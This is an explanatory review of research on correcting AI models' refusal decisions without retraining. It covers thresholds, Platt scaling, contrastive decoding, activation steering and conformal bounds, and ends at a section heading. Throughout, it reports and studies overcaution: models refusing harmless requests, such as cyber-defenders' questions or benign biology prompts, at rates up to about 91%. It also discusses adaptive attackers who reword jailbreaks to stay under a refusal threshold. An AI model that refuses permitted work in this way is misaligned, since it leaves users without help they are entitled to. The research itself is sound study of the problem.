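# Can post-hoc calibration of refusal decisions survive distribution shift and adaptive attackers?

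## What does it mean to calibrate a model's refusals?

Developers use examples and human feedback to train large language models to decline some requests. For example, a model should help write a cover letter but not a message that impersonates a bank. A refusal decision is the choice between answering a request and declining it, and it can be wrong in two ways. Over-refusal means declining a request that the model should answer, and under-refusal means answering one that it should decline. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives an early case of over-refusal in which Meta's Llama 2 declined to say where to buy a can of coke, apparently because the word can also mean cocaine.

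Developers often want to change how readily a model refuses without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A post-hoc correction does this by, for example, moving a threshold, rescaling a score, rewording the model's standing instructions or altering its internal activations. Many papers call the result a "calibrated" model. Statisticians define calibration more narrowly, and a safeguard that is perfectly calibrated by their definition can still refuse the wrong requests.

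### A score and a threshold

Most of these corrections apply to a system that gives a request *x* a score *s(x)* and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold *t*. A guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or replies as safe or unsafe, supplies a score directly. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) converted the raw numbers that such models assign to the words "safe" and "unsafe" into probabilities that add up to one (*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*).

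The score can also measure how close the main model is to refusing. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model to open each reply with a marker for a refusal or an answer. After training, the system emits the refusal marker only when its probability exceeds a threshold the user sets. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of refusal phrases.

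Raising the threshold *t* can turn refusals into answers but never answers into refusals, so over-refusals fall or stay level and under-refusals rise or stay level. Lowering *t* does the opposite, so moving the threshold can't reduce both. The same tradeoff appeared in a sweep of thresholds for *RISA* (2026), a method for correcting refusals, where a higher threshold slightly reduced over-refusal but could also make the model less safe on harmful prompts.

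Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with how observers pick out faint signals, gives the two ingredients separate names. Sensitivity, or *d′*, is the distance between the scores of harmful and harmless requests. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold between them. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, then

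*d′ = z(H) − z(F)* and *c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*,

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower *c* means a greater readiness to refuse.

The best evidence that an easy intervention mainly moves the criterion comes from *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026). They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions an operator writes. The average *c* was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models showed a difference in that direction. Making the instructions more explicit, with a rule for doubtful cases, lowered *c* from 0.506 to 0.363, while sensitivity barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that was not statistically significant.

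With *d′* held at 2.4, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 raises the share of harmful requests refused from about 74% to 82%, and the share of harmless ones refused from 4.0% to 6.7%. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact values, because the three frontier models received only 28 to 30 requests each, and a human rater agreed with the automated labels on just 69% of a sample of their replies.

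Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion*, found a similar split in the related problem of whether a model should use a tool. Adding a direction to a model's internal activations shifted its criterion without changing its weights. They also showed why a single accuracy figure misleads. Two models with opposite faults scored 0.65 and 0.64 on the same test. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples.

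### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Calibration is how closely the score matches the proportion of requests given that score that are harmful. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. Similarly, if a harmfulness score is calibrated, about 80% of the requests scored 0.8 should be harmful.

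Calibration is commonly measured with expected calibration error (ECE) or the Brier score. ECE sorts predictions into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency of harmful requests, and averages those gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with a harmful request counted as 1 and a harmless one as 0. Lower is better for both. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores rank harmful requests above harmless ones, whereas ECE ignores ranking.

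Suppose that 100 requests arrive, 20 of them harmful, and that a guard model only ever gives two scores.

| Raw score | Requests | Harmful | Share harmful | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 0.05 |

The guard model ranks requests well. A randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. But its scores are very poor as probabilities, with an ECE of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.46 and a Brier score of 0.314. A system that gave every request a score of 0.20 would do better on both measures, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, even though it could not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

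With the threshold at 0.5, the guard model refuses all 100 requests, 80 of them harmless. Platt scaling, a standard form of recalibration, takes the logit of the score, *z = ln(s / (1 − s))*, and replaces the score with *σ(az + b)*, where *σ* is the logistic function and *a* and *b* are fitted to labelled examples. Here *a* ≈ 2.42 and *b* ≈ −3.92, which gives the scores in the last column of the table. ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.07. At the same threshold, the system now refuses 20 requests and makes eight mistakes, refusing four harmless requests and answering four harmful ones.

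A threshold of 0.75 on the raw scores would have done exactly the same. As long as *a* is positive, *σ(az + b)* rises whenever *z* rises, so any two requests keep their order. The rule *σ(az + b) > t* is just the rule

*z > [ln(t / (1 − t)) − b] / a*

in other clothes. Rescaling moves the operating point, the particular mix of over-refusals and under-refusals that the system produces, but it adds no new mixes to choose from. Four harmful requests still sit below four harmless ones, and no choice of *a*, *b* and *t* gets all eight right. Temperature scaling, which divides *z* by one positive number, has even less room. It never carries a score across 0.5, so at that threshold it changes no decision at all.

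Calibration is still worth having, because it lets an operator calculate the refusal threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as declining a harmless one, refusing is better whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1. At that threshold, a model using the raw scores refuses every request, including 80 harmless ones, for a total penalty of 80. With the rescaled scores, it refuses 4 harmless requests and answers 4 harmful ones, for a total penalty of 4 + 9 × 4 = 40.

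Real guard models show the same gap between accuracy and calibration. Liu and colleagues tested several on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. One of the guard models, WildGuard, classified the prompts with an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

Rescaling a refusal score does not help if the score tracks vocabulary instead of danger. *Defensive Refusal Bias* draws on 2,390 real examples from a student cyber-defence competition. Models refused defenders' requests that contained security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. With a higher refusal threshold, models would answer more of those defenders, but also any attacker whose request has the same score.

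### How refusal research uses the word

Papers on refusal mostly use "calibration" for any reduction in refusal errors. Röttger and colleagues call a model well calibrated if it answers safe prompts and, for most purposes, refuses unsafe ones. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to behaviour on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a danger. A model could improve on either measure without producing any probabilities.

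Three benchmarks recur in this literature. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 automatically written safe prompts that models may refuse, about 1,000 of which form a hard set, and 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours and a standard procedure for testing how often attacks elicit them.

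Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. This is roughly what we would expect if the models differed more in their thresholds than in their ability to tell the prompts apart. The older over-refusal tests have since become too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that six production models came close to saturating them in August 2026.

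Biology prompts still separate models sharply. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in sets of three. Within a set the task stays the same and the target changes, from a harmless human protein to one from a serious pathogen and then to a "dual-use" one, such as a listed toxin. A further 15 prompts openly seek to optimise something harmful, and any model should refuse them. Eight models refused those at least 95% of the time. The same eight refused the harmless prompts at wildly different rates:

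| Model | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% |

The online leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* gives the range as 3% to 91% across nine models because it includes Claude Opus 4.8, which the company tested after the paper's snapshot. Refusal rates on dangerous biology prompts also vary widely, from under 10% to almost 100% across the 52 models in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

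Weidener and colleagues measure "safety calibration" with Youden's *J*, the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. Strictly speaking, this measures discrimination at one threshold rather than calibration. Grok 4.20 scores 0.787 and Kimi K2.6 scores 0.038. The score depends heavily on which dangerous prompts are used. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.132 with the dual-use prompts but 0.922 when the 15 openly harmful prompts replace them. Because the dual-use prompts are framed as legitimate research, a low refusal rate on them may reflect a different view of what a model should refuse.

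*J* also changes with the threshold. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%, and *J* fell from 0.671 to 0.234. The paper treats this as a loss of discrimination, but a lower threshold on an unchanged score would produce the same figures, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt. The threshold could also be set outside the model. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues conclude that they measured Anthropic's whole service, including any filters around the model.

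### Changed prompts and adaptive attackers

Fitting a threshold or a Platt curve requires labelled examples, and the fit is reliable only to the extent that those examples resemble later traffic. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, but deployment can break that assumption in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct decision for each input stays the same. Suppose an operator fits the threshold on English prompts and then launches the service in Brazil. The model should answer both "How do I kill a Python process?" and "Como eu mato um processo em Python?", but the two prompts may receive different scores. The shift can make both the ranking and the calibration of the scores worse.

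Label shift changes the share of requests that are harmful, while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. A prompt such as "Write a text message from my bank asking for a password" might go from rare to daily during a wave of fraud, or the reverse. Suppose the harmful share in the worked example falls from 20% to 2%. The score still ranks requests as well as before, but only about 25% of those with a rescaled score of 0.80 are now harmful.

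A change in refusal policy changes which prompts a model should refuse. An operator may decide before an election that its assistant should no longer answer "Which party should I vote for?" The prompt and its score stay the same, but answering it now counts as under-refusal. Jain and colleagues point out that the criteria for refusing keep changing and vary between uses. Old labels don't reflect the new policy, so somebody has to label examples again.

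An adaptive attacker differs from all of these because the inputs depend on the safeguard. Unlike users in Brazil, an attacker words prompts to stay under the threshold and can change them when the operator moves it. Static attacks, such as a fixed list of old jailbreaks, are closer to covariate shift because the prompts are unusual but do not change in response to the defence. An operator can collect them, refit the threshold and measure the improvement, but still know little about how well the new threshold will work against an attacker who starts searching for jailbreaks afterwards.

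A safeguard with a low average attack success rate can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose 1% of the possible rewordings of a harmful request score below the threshold. Mazeika and colleagues define attack success rate as the percentage of test cases that elicit the harmful behaviour, which here would be 1%. But an attacker who tries 100 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and one who learns from each failure may need fewer. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts the attacker gets.

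## How can refusals be corrected without retraining the model?

Moving a refusal threshold requires a score, but an ordinary chat model outputs only text. Researchers have worked around this by training a model to label its reply before writing it, comparing its word choices under two sets of instructions, rewriting the user's prompt, and changing the model's activations while it runs. Each method needs something prepared beforehand, such as labelled prompts, a special instruction or a search for trigger words.

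### Refusal tokens

The closest method to an adjustable control is the threshold *T* that Jain and colleagues set on the probability of their refusal marker. The model must first be fine-tuned on replies that begin with the markers, so the method can't be used on a finished model whose weights must stay fixed. After that one round of training, changing the refusal rate takes almost no work.

The experiment used Llama 3 8B, by now an old and small model, and CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline for one of five kinds of reason. These include safety, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. The training data had about 10,000 such requests and about 1,000 "contrast" requests, which look similar but which the model should answer. The test set had 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 to answer.

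Lowering *T* increased both correct and incorrect refusals, as with any single threshold. The model wrongly refused 13.3% of the contrast requests with ordinary sampling and 22.8% at *T* = 0.1, while the F1 score fell from 0.940 to 0.938. Including contrast examples in the training data helped more than adjusting *T*, since a model trained without them wrongly refused 32.9%.

Separate markers for the five categories gave better results. Setting *T* = 0.1 for two of them raised refusals from 85.2% to 90.1% in one category and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Five thresholds allow combinations of errors that one threshold can't reach. However, Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same CoCoNot test requests on which they reported the gain, so some of the gain may come from fitting the thresholds to those requests.

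The threshold also controls the marker more tightly than it controls the reply. The automated judge classified 46 of the 323 replies that opened with the answer marker as refusals. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error between predicted and actual refusals only from 0.27 to 0.23. An operator who sets *T* to get a particular refusal rate would still need to measure the resulting rate.

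### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding needs no training. The system runs the model twice on the same request, with different instructions, and uses the gap between the two sets of next-word probabilities to make a refusal more or less likely. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, use the words of their title as the special instruction. Their method, adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD), handles each of the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) in four steps:

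1. It computes next-token probabilities for the request alone, and again with the refusal instruction in front.
2. It subtracts the raw scores of the plain run from those of the instructed run and converts the result into a probability distribution, *ΔP*. Openers such as "Sorry" get high values.
3. It checks whether the runs agree. They agree if both rank the same token first and the plain run's top probability is at least 90% of the instructed run's.
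4. If they agree, it picks the token with the highest value of *P + 4.5ΔP*, where *P* is the instructed run's distribution. If they disagree, it uses *P − 4.5ΔP*.

A filter also excludes any token less than 1% as likely as the plain run's favourite. Without it, the replies often came out garbled.

The third step is based on the idea that a model refuses a harmful request in much the same way with or without the instruction, so agreement between the runs suggests that the refusal is right. If the runs disagree, the refusal is probably a reflex. When Qwen3 8B was asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, the probability that its first word would be "I", the start of an apology, was 60.8%, compared with 0.9% for "Kill" and 0.4% for "Sure". After the subtraction, the probability of "Kill" was 90.3%, and the model went on to explain the game.

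However, AdaCD uses the steadiness of the model's refusal as a stand-in for danger instead of measuring harm directly. If a model firmly refuses a harmless request in the same words both times, AdaCD strengthens that refusal. This may partly explain why it helped Gemma 2 9B less. That model refused 78.7% of the OR-Bench prompts before the correction and 62.6% after it.

Averaged over three sets of harmless prompts, the refusal rate fell from 32.6% to 16.6% on Llama 3 8B, from 41.2% to 33.0% on Gemma 2 and from 14.8% to 7.9% on Qwen3 8B. Qi and colleagues report a reduction of 10.35%, which is the average fall in percentage points and corresponds to a relative reduction of about 35%.

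They also report that refusals of malicious prompts rose by 0.13 percentage points. Their main results give a rise of about 0.07 points, and the 0.13 figure can be reproduced only with a slightly lower Llama 3 baseline from their appendix. The discrepancy hardly matters, because neither number differs meaningfully from zero. All three models already scored above 99% on those prompts, so the test could have shown a large loss but not a large gain.

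The agreement check makes AdaCD refuse more malicious prompts, but also more harmless ones. A simpler version that always subtracts *ΔP* reduced average refusals of harmless prompts to 14.8%, compared with 19.2% for AdaCD, but its refusals of malicious prompts fell to 97.5%, compared with 99.6% for AdaCD.

### Changing the prompt

Operators can also try to remove whatever set off the refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces XSB, a benchmark of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, each marked with the words most likely to cause a refusal. The paper then uses SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a model's output, to find the trigger automatically. On Llama 3.1 8B, SHAP matched the marked words 82% of the time.

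Once the system has identified a trigger word, it can tell the model to ignore the word, have a language model rephrase the request, or reduce the model's attention to the word. Reducing attention requires access to the model's internals, so customers with only API access can't do it. The table gives the percentage of safe prompts answered, followed by the percentage of unsafe prompts answered.

| Model | No change | Ignore the word | Rephrase | Reduce attention |
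|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94.0 / 39.0 | 95.4 / 40.5 | 97.9 / 43.2 | 96.8 / 50.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.8 / 28.5 | 92.1 / 30.5 | 97.5 / 32.0 | 96.4 / 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.4 / 65.0 | 91.5 / 68.5 | 96.8 / 68.0 | 93.6 / 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6 / 68.5 | 93.0 / 71.0 | 98.7 / 70.0 | 96.0 / 71.5 |

Every change made every model answer more harmful and harmless prompts alike. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, where Yuan and colleagues describe the safety protections as robust, though they acknowledge the tradeoff later in the paper. The likely cause is that these methods play down the word that makes a request look harmful without first checking whether the request is harmful. The word "strangle" is misleading in "How do I strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?", but it is the best evidence of harm in a request about strangling a person.

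Rephrasing was still clearly better than reducing attention. On all four models, it led to more answers to safe prompts and fewer to unsafe ones, so intervening deeper inside the model isn't necessarily more precise.

All these results are for single prompts. Yuan and colleagues also built a conversational benchmark, MS-XSB, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, but tested only unmodified models on it. In one scenario, the user is learning German and asks for translations of alarming sentences. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, though many would be unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all twenty, which implies a rate of about 51% from the sixth turn on. Qwen2-VL started below 40% and ended at 27%.

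Some of that decline comes from the design of the test. The scenario appears only in the opening message, and each later turn includes just the new prompt and up to four of the model's most recent replies. By the sixth turn, the reply to the opening message is no longer included either. A model that sees a sentence about buying weapons, with little to show that the user is studying German, has some reason to refuse. The test therefore measures memory for context as well as over-refusal. It still shows that a model can behave quite differently in a long conversation, and there are no results for the three prompt fixes in that setting.

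### Steering activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. Activation steering adds a fixed direction *w* to that state:

*h′ = h + αw*.

Researchers usually find *w* by averaging the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as ones the model refuses and ones it answers. *α* sets the strength of the steering. If *w* points towards refusal, a positive *α* produces more refusals and a negative *α* fewer. Fitting the method means choosing the prompts, the layer and *α*. At run time, the method requires one addition per token at each steered layer.

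Removing a direction is a different operation. If *w* has length one, the formula is

*h′ = h − (w·h)w*,

where *w·h* measures how far the state already points along *w*. Suppose that a model refuses whenever this value exceeds 0.5, and that a harmful prompt has a value of 3 and a harmless one a value of 1. The model refuses both. Adding *w* with *α* = −2 changes the values to 1 and −1, so the model now refuses only the harmful prompt. Removing *w* changes both values to 0, so the model answers both and can no longer use this direction to tell them apart.

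Adding the direction therefore works like changing a threshold, as it did in Dong and colleagues' tool-use experiment, at least until later layers mix the numbers. Removing it discards information. *RISA* reports that removing the refusal direction from Qwen2.5 3B cut refusals from 26% to zero on OR-Bench, but also from 68% to zero on HarmBench.

*Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed direction with one that depends on the current hidden state. The method, Energy Landscape Steering (ELS), starts with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from a medical safety dataset. The unmodified model replies to each prompt, and ELS labels the hidden states behind the reply good if the model answered a harmless prompt or refused a harmful one, and bad if it did the reverse. A small neural network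 for each layer then learns to assign each state *h* a number *E(h)*, the "energy", that is low for good states and high for bad ones.

At run time, ELS nudges the hidden state downhill:

*h′ = h − η∇E(h)*.

The gradient *∇E(h)* points in the direction where energy increases fastest, and *η* sets the step size. If the energy were linear, *E(h) = −w·h*, the formula would reduce to *h′ = h + ηw*, which is ordinary steering. The learned function is curved, so ELS can push two prompts in different directions and could in principle reduce both over-refusal and under-refusal.

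On Llama 3.1 8B, ELS seems to have reduced unnecessary refusals without increasing harmful answers. The share of hard OR-Bench prompts the model answered rose from 57.3% to 82.6%, while harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 10.7% to 9.4%. A competing method that removes a fixed direction raised the OR-Bench rate to 76.6% but also raised harmful answers to 14.6%. Llama 2 7B improved most with ELS, from 14.8% to 78.4% on OR-Bench, though harmful answers rose from 1.6% to 2.5%, or about five more out of 512. Jiang and colleagues also trained the energy network on a different set of 2,000 prompts and got 83.7% on OR-Bench with Llama 3.1, so the result doesn't depend on the medical data.

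Their method of detecting refusals weakens this evidence. They labeled the training replies by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", and scored the main tests in a similar way. A model that learned to decline without using the listed phrases would appear to have improved. Qi and colleagues rejected keyword scoring for their own tests because vocabulary varies so much between models.

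ELS also needs separate tuning for every model. Llama 3.1 8B used a step size of 0.1, three steps per token and 15 layers, while Llama 2 7B used 0.95, twelve steps and 12 layers. An operator who upgrades to a new model has to collect new hidden states, train new energy networks and search for new settings. Jiang and colleagues say the training takes minutes, far less time than fine-tuning, but the operator still has to notice that the old correction no longer fits.

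### Damping attention heads

A more recent method intervenes on individual attention heads, the components that control how much each word's representation draws on other words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* that a few heads wrongly connect harmless nouns with refusal. To find these heads, they had GPT-4o write 30 pairs of questions that differ only in the noun, such as one about killing a process and one about killing a person. They then selected the heads that attend much more to the noun in the harmless version than in the harmful one.

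At run time, the system checks whether the first token of the reply looks more like a stock refusal phrase than like the user's words. If it does, the system multiplies the output of the selected heads by a number below one. It also runs the original model with a strict safety prompt and combines the two sets of token scores. For the first token, it subtracts the safety-prompted scores, which makes an automatic refusal less likely. For later tokens, it shifts the scores towards the safety-prompted ones, so the safety prompt can still influence the rest of the reply.

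Damping heads differs from ordinary steering, which pushes every state in the same direction, because it weakens whatever signal the chosen heads carry. Combining the scores, however, is a form of contrastive decoding, and the method depends heavily on it. The unmodified Llama 3 8B answered 85% of OKTest, another set of harmless prompts with alarming words. Either part alone lowered this share, to 70% with damping and 77% with the combined scores, but using both raised it to 96%.

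One of the paper's examples shows the same dependence for a harmful prompt. The prompt asked for a hateful description of Islam, and the original model rejected the premise. With the heads damped, the model wrote the description. Adding the safety-prompted scores restored the rejection.

The full method raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered from 34% to 87% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 59% to 86% on Llama 3 8B. The rate of successful defence against harmful prompts fell from 95% to 92% and from 93% to 90%, respectively. Both measures improved on the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B. Wang and colleagues did the safety training of these models themselves, so the gains aren't direct evidence of how the method would work on a developer's finished model. They also chose the method's settings using 90 prompts, 60 of which came from OR-Bench and AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. Both datasets were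 also used in the tests, so the OKTest results are better evidence about unfamiliar prompts.

### AdaCD on other models

All the AdaCD results so far come from its inventors. *RISA* includes a rerun of AdaCD with the default settings on three smaller models, using 200 prompts from each dataset. The table gives the rates before and after the correction.

| Model | HarmBench: refused | HarmBench: unsafe answers | OR-Bench: refused |
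|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.26 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.04 → 0.02 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.55 → 0.57 |

Correct refusals fell by 10 and 15 percentage points on two of the models, whereas Qi and colleagues had found no loss. With 200 prompts, the rough 95% margin of error on the difference is eight to ten points, if the two runs count as independent samples. The 15-point fall is well outside that margin, and the 10-point fall is only just outside it. The two-point rise on Qwen3 4B could easily be chance.

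The benefit mostly disappeared as well. Qi and colleagues had cut OR-Bench refusals on Qwen3 8B from 30.6% to 16.7%, but refusals rose slightly in the rerun on a smaller related model.

On Qwen2.5 3B, refusals of HarmBench prompts fell by ten points but unsafe answers rose by only one, so most of the replies that were no longer refusals contained nothing the judges considered unsafe. Qi and colleagues describe checking replies to malicious prompts for harmful content, which is closer to the middle column of the table than to the first. On that measure, the losses are one, seven and two points. They also noticed that too strong a correction made replies to malicious prompts more neutral. Their ablations on Llama 3 8B favoured a strength of 4.5, which may be too strong for a model with 3 billion parameters.

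The models also differed in how often they refused before AdaCD was applied. Those in the original tests refused nearly every malicious prompt, while those in the rerun refused only 67% to 77% of the HarmBench prompts. AdaCD strengthens a refusal only when the model is nearly as confident in the plain run as in the instructed one, so it is more likely to treat a hesitant refusal of a harmful prompt as a mistake and weaken it. That would explain why the losses appeared on the two models with the weakest refusals, though three models are too few to establish this.

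The rerun also has weaknesses. It used a different judge, capped replies at 256 tokens instead of 512, and tested AdaCD as a baseline for a new method. Another baseline, which added the refusal direction, made the models refuse 98% to 100% of OR-Bench prompts but at most 1% of HarmBench prompts. Adding a direction that promotes refusal shouldn't make a model answer harmful requests, and the direction appears to have had opposite signs on the two sets. This is a reason to check the comparison before relying on it, although it doesn't show that anything went wrong with AdaCD.

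The two papers do agree about SelfCD, an older method that always subtracts the refusal signal. It reduced refusals of harmful prompts on all three models in each paper. On HarmBench, the refusal rate fell by 7 to 22 points.

The rerun is decent evidence that AdaCD's default settings don't carry over reliably to smaller models, even ones from the Llama and Qwen families. It doesn't show that the original results were wrong, because the models, harmful prompts, judge and reply length all changed at once. Running the original three models on HarmBench and scoring the replies with both judges would show how much of the difference comes from the tests. Trying weaker corrections on the 3-billion-parameter models would show whether the method itself fails there or just needs different settings.

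## What does a calibrated refusal threshold guarantee?

With the corrections described so far, an operator picks a setting and then measures how many errors it produces. With conformal calibration, the operator instead picks an acceptable error rate, and the method finds a threshold that meets it by ranking the scores of labelled examples. The bound on the error rate holds even for a poor score, but only if later requests resemble the examples in a specific way. *RISA*, the source of the AdaCD rerun, proposes a full system of this kind.

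### How RISA corrects a reply

RISA lets the unmodified model write a reply and then decides whether to keep it:

1. The model writes its first reply, and a text matcher checks whether that reply is a refusal.
2. Fixed rules look for clear patterns in the prompt. A match gives a score of 0.05 for a harmless context or 0.95 for a request to refuse.
3. If no rule matches, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) scores the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Platt scaling turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
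4. A support check measures how far that hidden state lies from those of the probe's training prompts. If it is too far away, RISA discards the score.
5. RISA compares the score with two thresholds and picks an action.

| Score | First reply was a refusal | First reply was an answer |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Ask the model to try again, with safety guidance | Keep it |
| Between the thresholds | Keep it | Keep it |
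| At or above the upper threshold | Keep it | Replace it with a fixed refusal |
| No score | Keep it | Keep it |

The probe is a logistic regression trained on 1,188 prompts. The Platt curve and the support check are fitted on a second set of 175 prompts, and the two thresholds are set on a third set of 175, with 75 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. Each model needs its own probe and thresholds. For example, the thresholds are 0.57 and 0.69 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.39 and 0.63 for Qwen2.5 3B.

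### Deriving the bound from ranks

RISA's error allowance, *ε*, is 0.05. To set the upper threshold, it adds one to the number of harmless calibration prompts (75), multiplies the result by *ε*, and rounds down, so 0.05 × 76 = 3.8 becomes 3. It then places the threshold just above the third-highest harmless score.

A new harmless prompt can cross the threshold only if its score ranks in the top three when added to the 75 old harmless scores. If the new score is equally likely to take any of the 76 places, the probability that it crosses is at most 3/76, or about 3.9%.

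The lower threshold is set the same way, just below the fifth-lowest of the 100 harmful scores, so a new harmful prompt falls below it with probability at most 5/101, or 5.0%. Both figures assume that every calibration prompt received a score. RISA drops any that fail the support check, which changes the fractions slightly but never raises them above *ε*.

The words "equally likely" depend on the scores being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. There are 76! ways to order 76 distinct scores, and 75! of them put any particular score last. Exchangeability makes these orderings equally probable, so the newest score has a 75!/76! = 1/76 chance of being any particular one of the 76 values. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) isolate this step in their proof in *Conformal Prediction Under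 Covariate Shift*.

Nothing else in the argument depends on the data. The bound would hold even if the probe were useless, although RISA would then rarely correct anything. Platt scaling doesn't affect the bound either, because the argument uses only ranks.

If the probe separates the two classes well, the fifth-lowest harmful score is above the third-highest harmless one, which puts the thresholds in the wrong order. RISA then swaps them, which makes both corrections stricter than the bounds require and leaves a gap between the thresholds where RISA does nothing.

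Neither bound limits how many harmful requests the system answers. The 5.0% bound limits how often a harmful prompt scores low enough to trigger a second attempt at answering. If the base model answers a harmful prompt and the score falls in the middle gap, RISA keeps the answer. Qwen3 4B initially answered 27 of the 100 harmful XSTest prompts, and RISA replaced 20 of those answers with refusals. The guarantee doesn't cover the seven answers that remained.

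### Results on 800 prompts

The safety test used 200 prompts from each of HarmBench, OR-Bench, XSTest and Do-Not-Answer, which contains questions that a responsible model should decline. The table shows the share of prompts refused before and after RISA.

| Model | HarmBench (harmful) | Do-Not-Answer (harmful) | XSTest (harmful) | OR-Bench (harmless) | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
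| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 → 0.90 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.12 → 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.96 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.77 → 0.95 | 0.55 → 0.92 | 0.78 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.46 | 0.07 → 0.13 |

The refusal rate on harmful prompts rose in all nine cases, by 0.12 to 0.44. The largest gain was for Llama on Do-Not-Answer, but most of those new refusals replaced replies that were already safe, since two automated judges had found unsafe content in only about 3% of the unmodified model's replies. HarmBench gives better evidence of a real improvement, since unsafe answers fell from 29% to 2% for Llama and from 20% to 7% for Qwen2.5.

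On harmless prompts, only two of the six changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons: Qwen3 improved on OR-Bench, and Llama got worse on XSTest.

Part of the reason is that the two corrections aren't equally reliable. Using a fixed refusal always produces a refusal, but a model that gets a second chance to answer may refuse again. RISA asked Qwen3 to try again on 84 OR-Bench prompts. In a version with only this correction, refusals fell from 55% to 45% of the 200 prompts, a drop of about 20 prompts.

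### Did XSTest break the guarantee?

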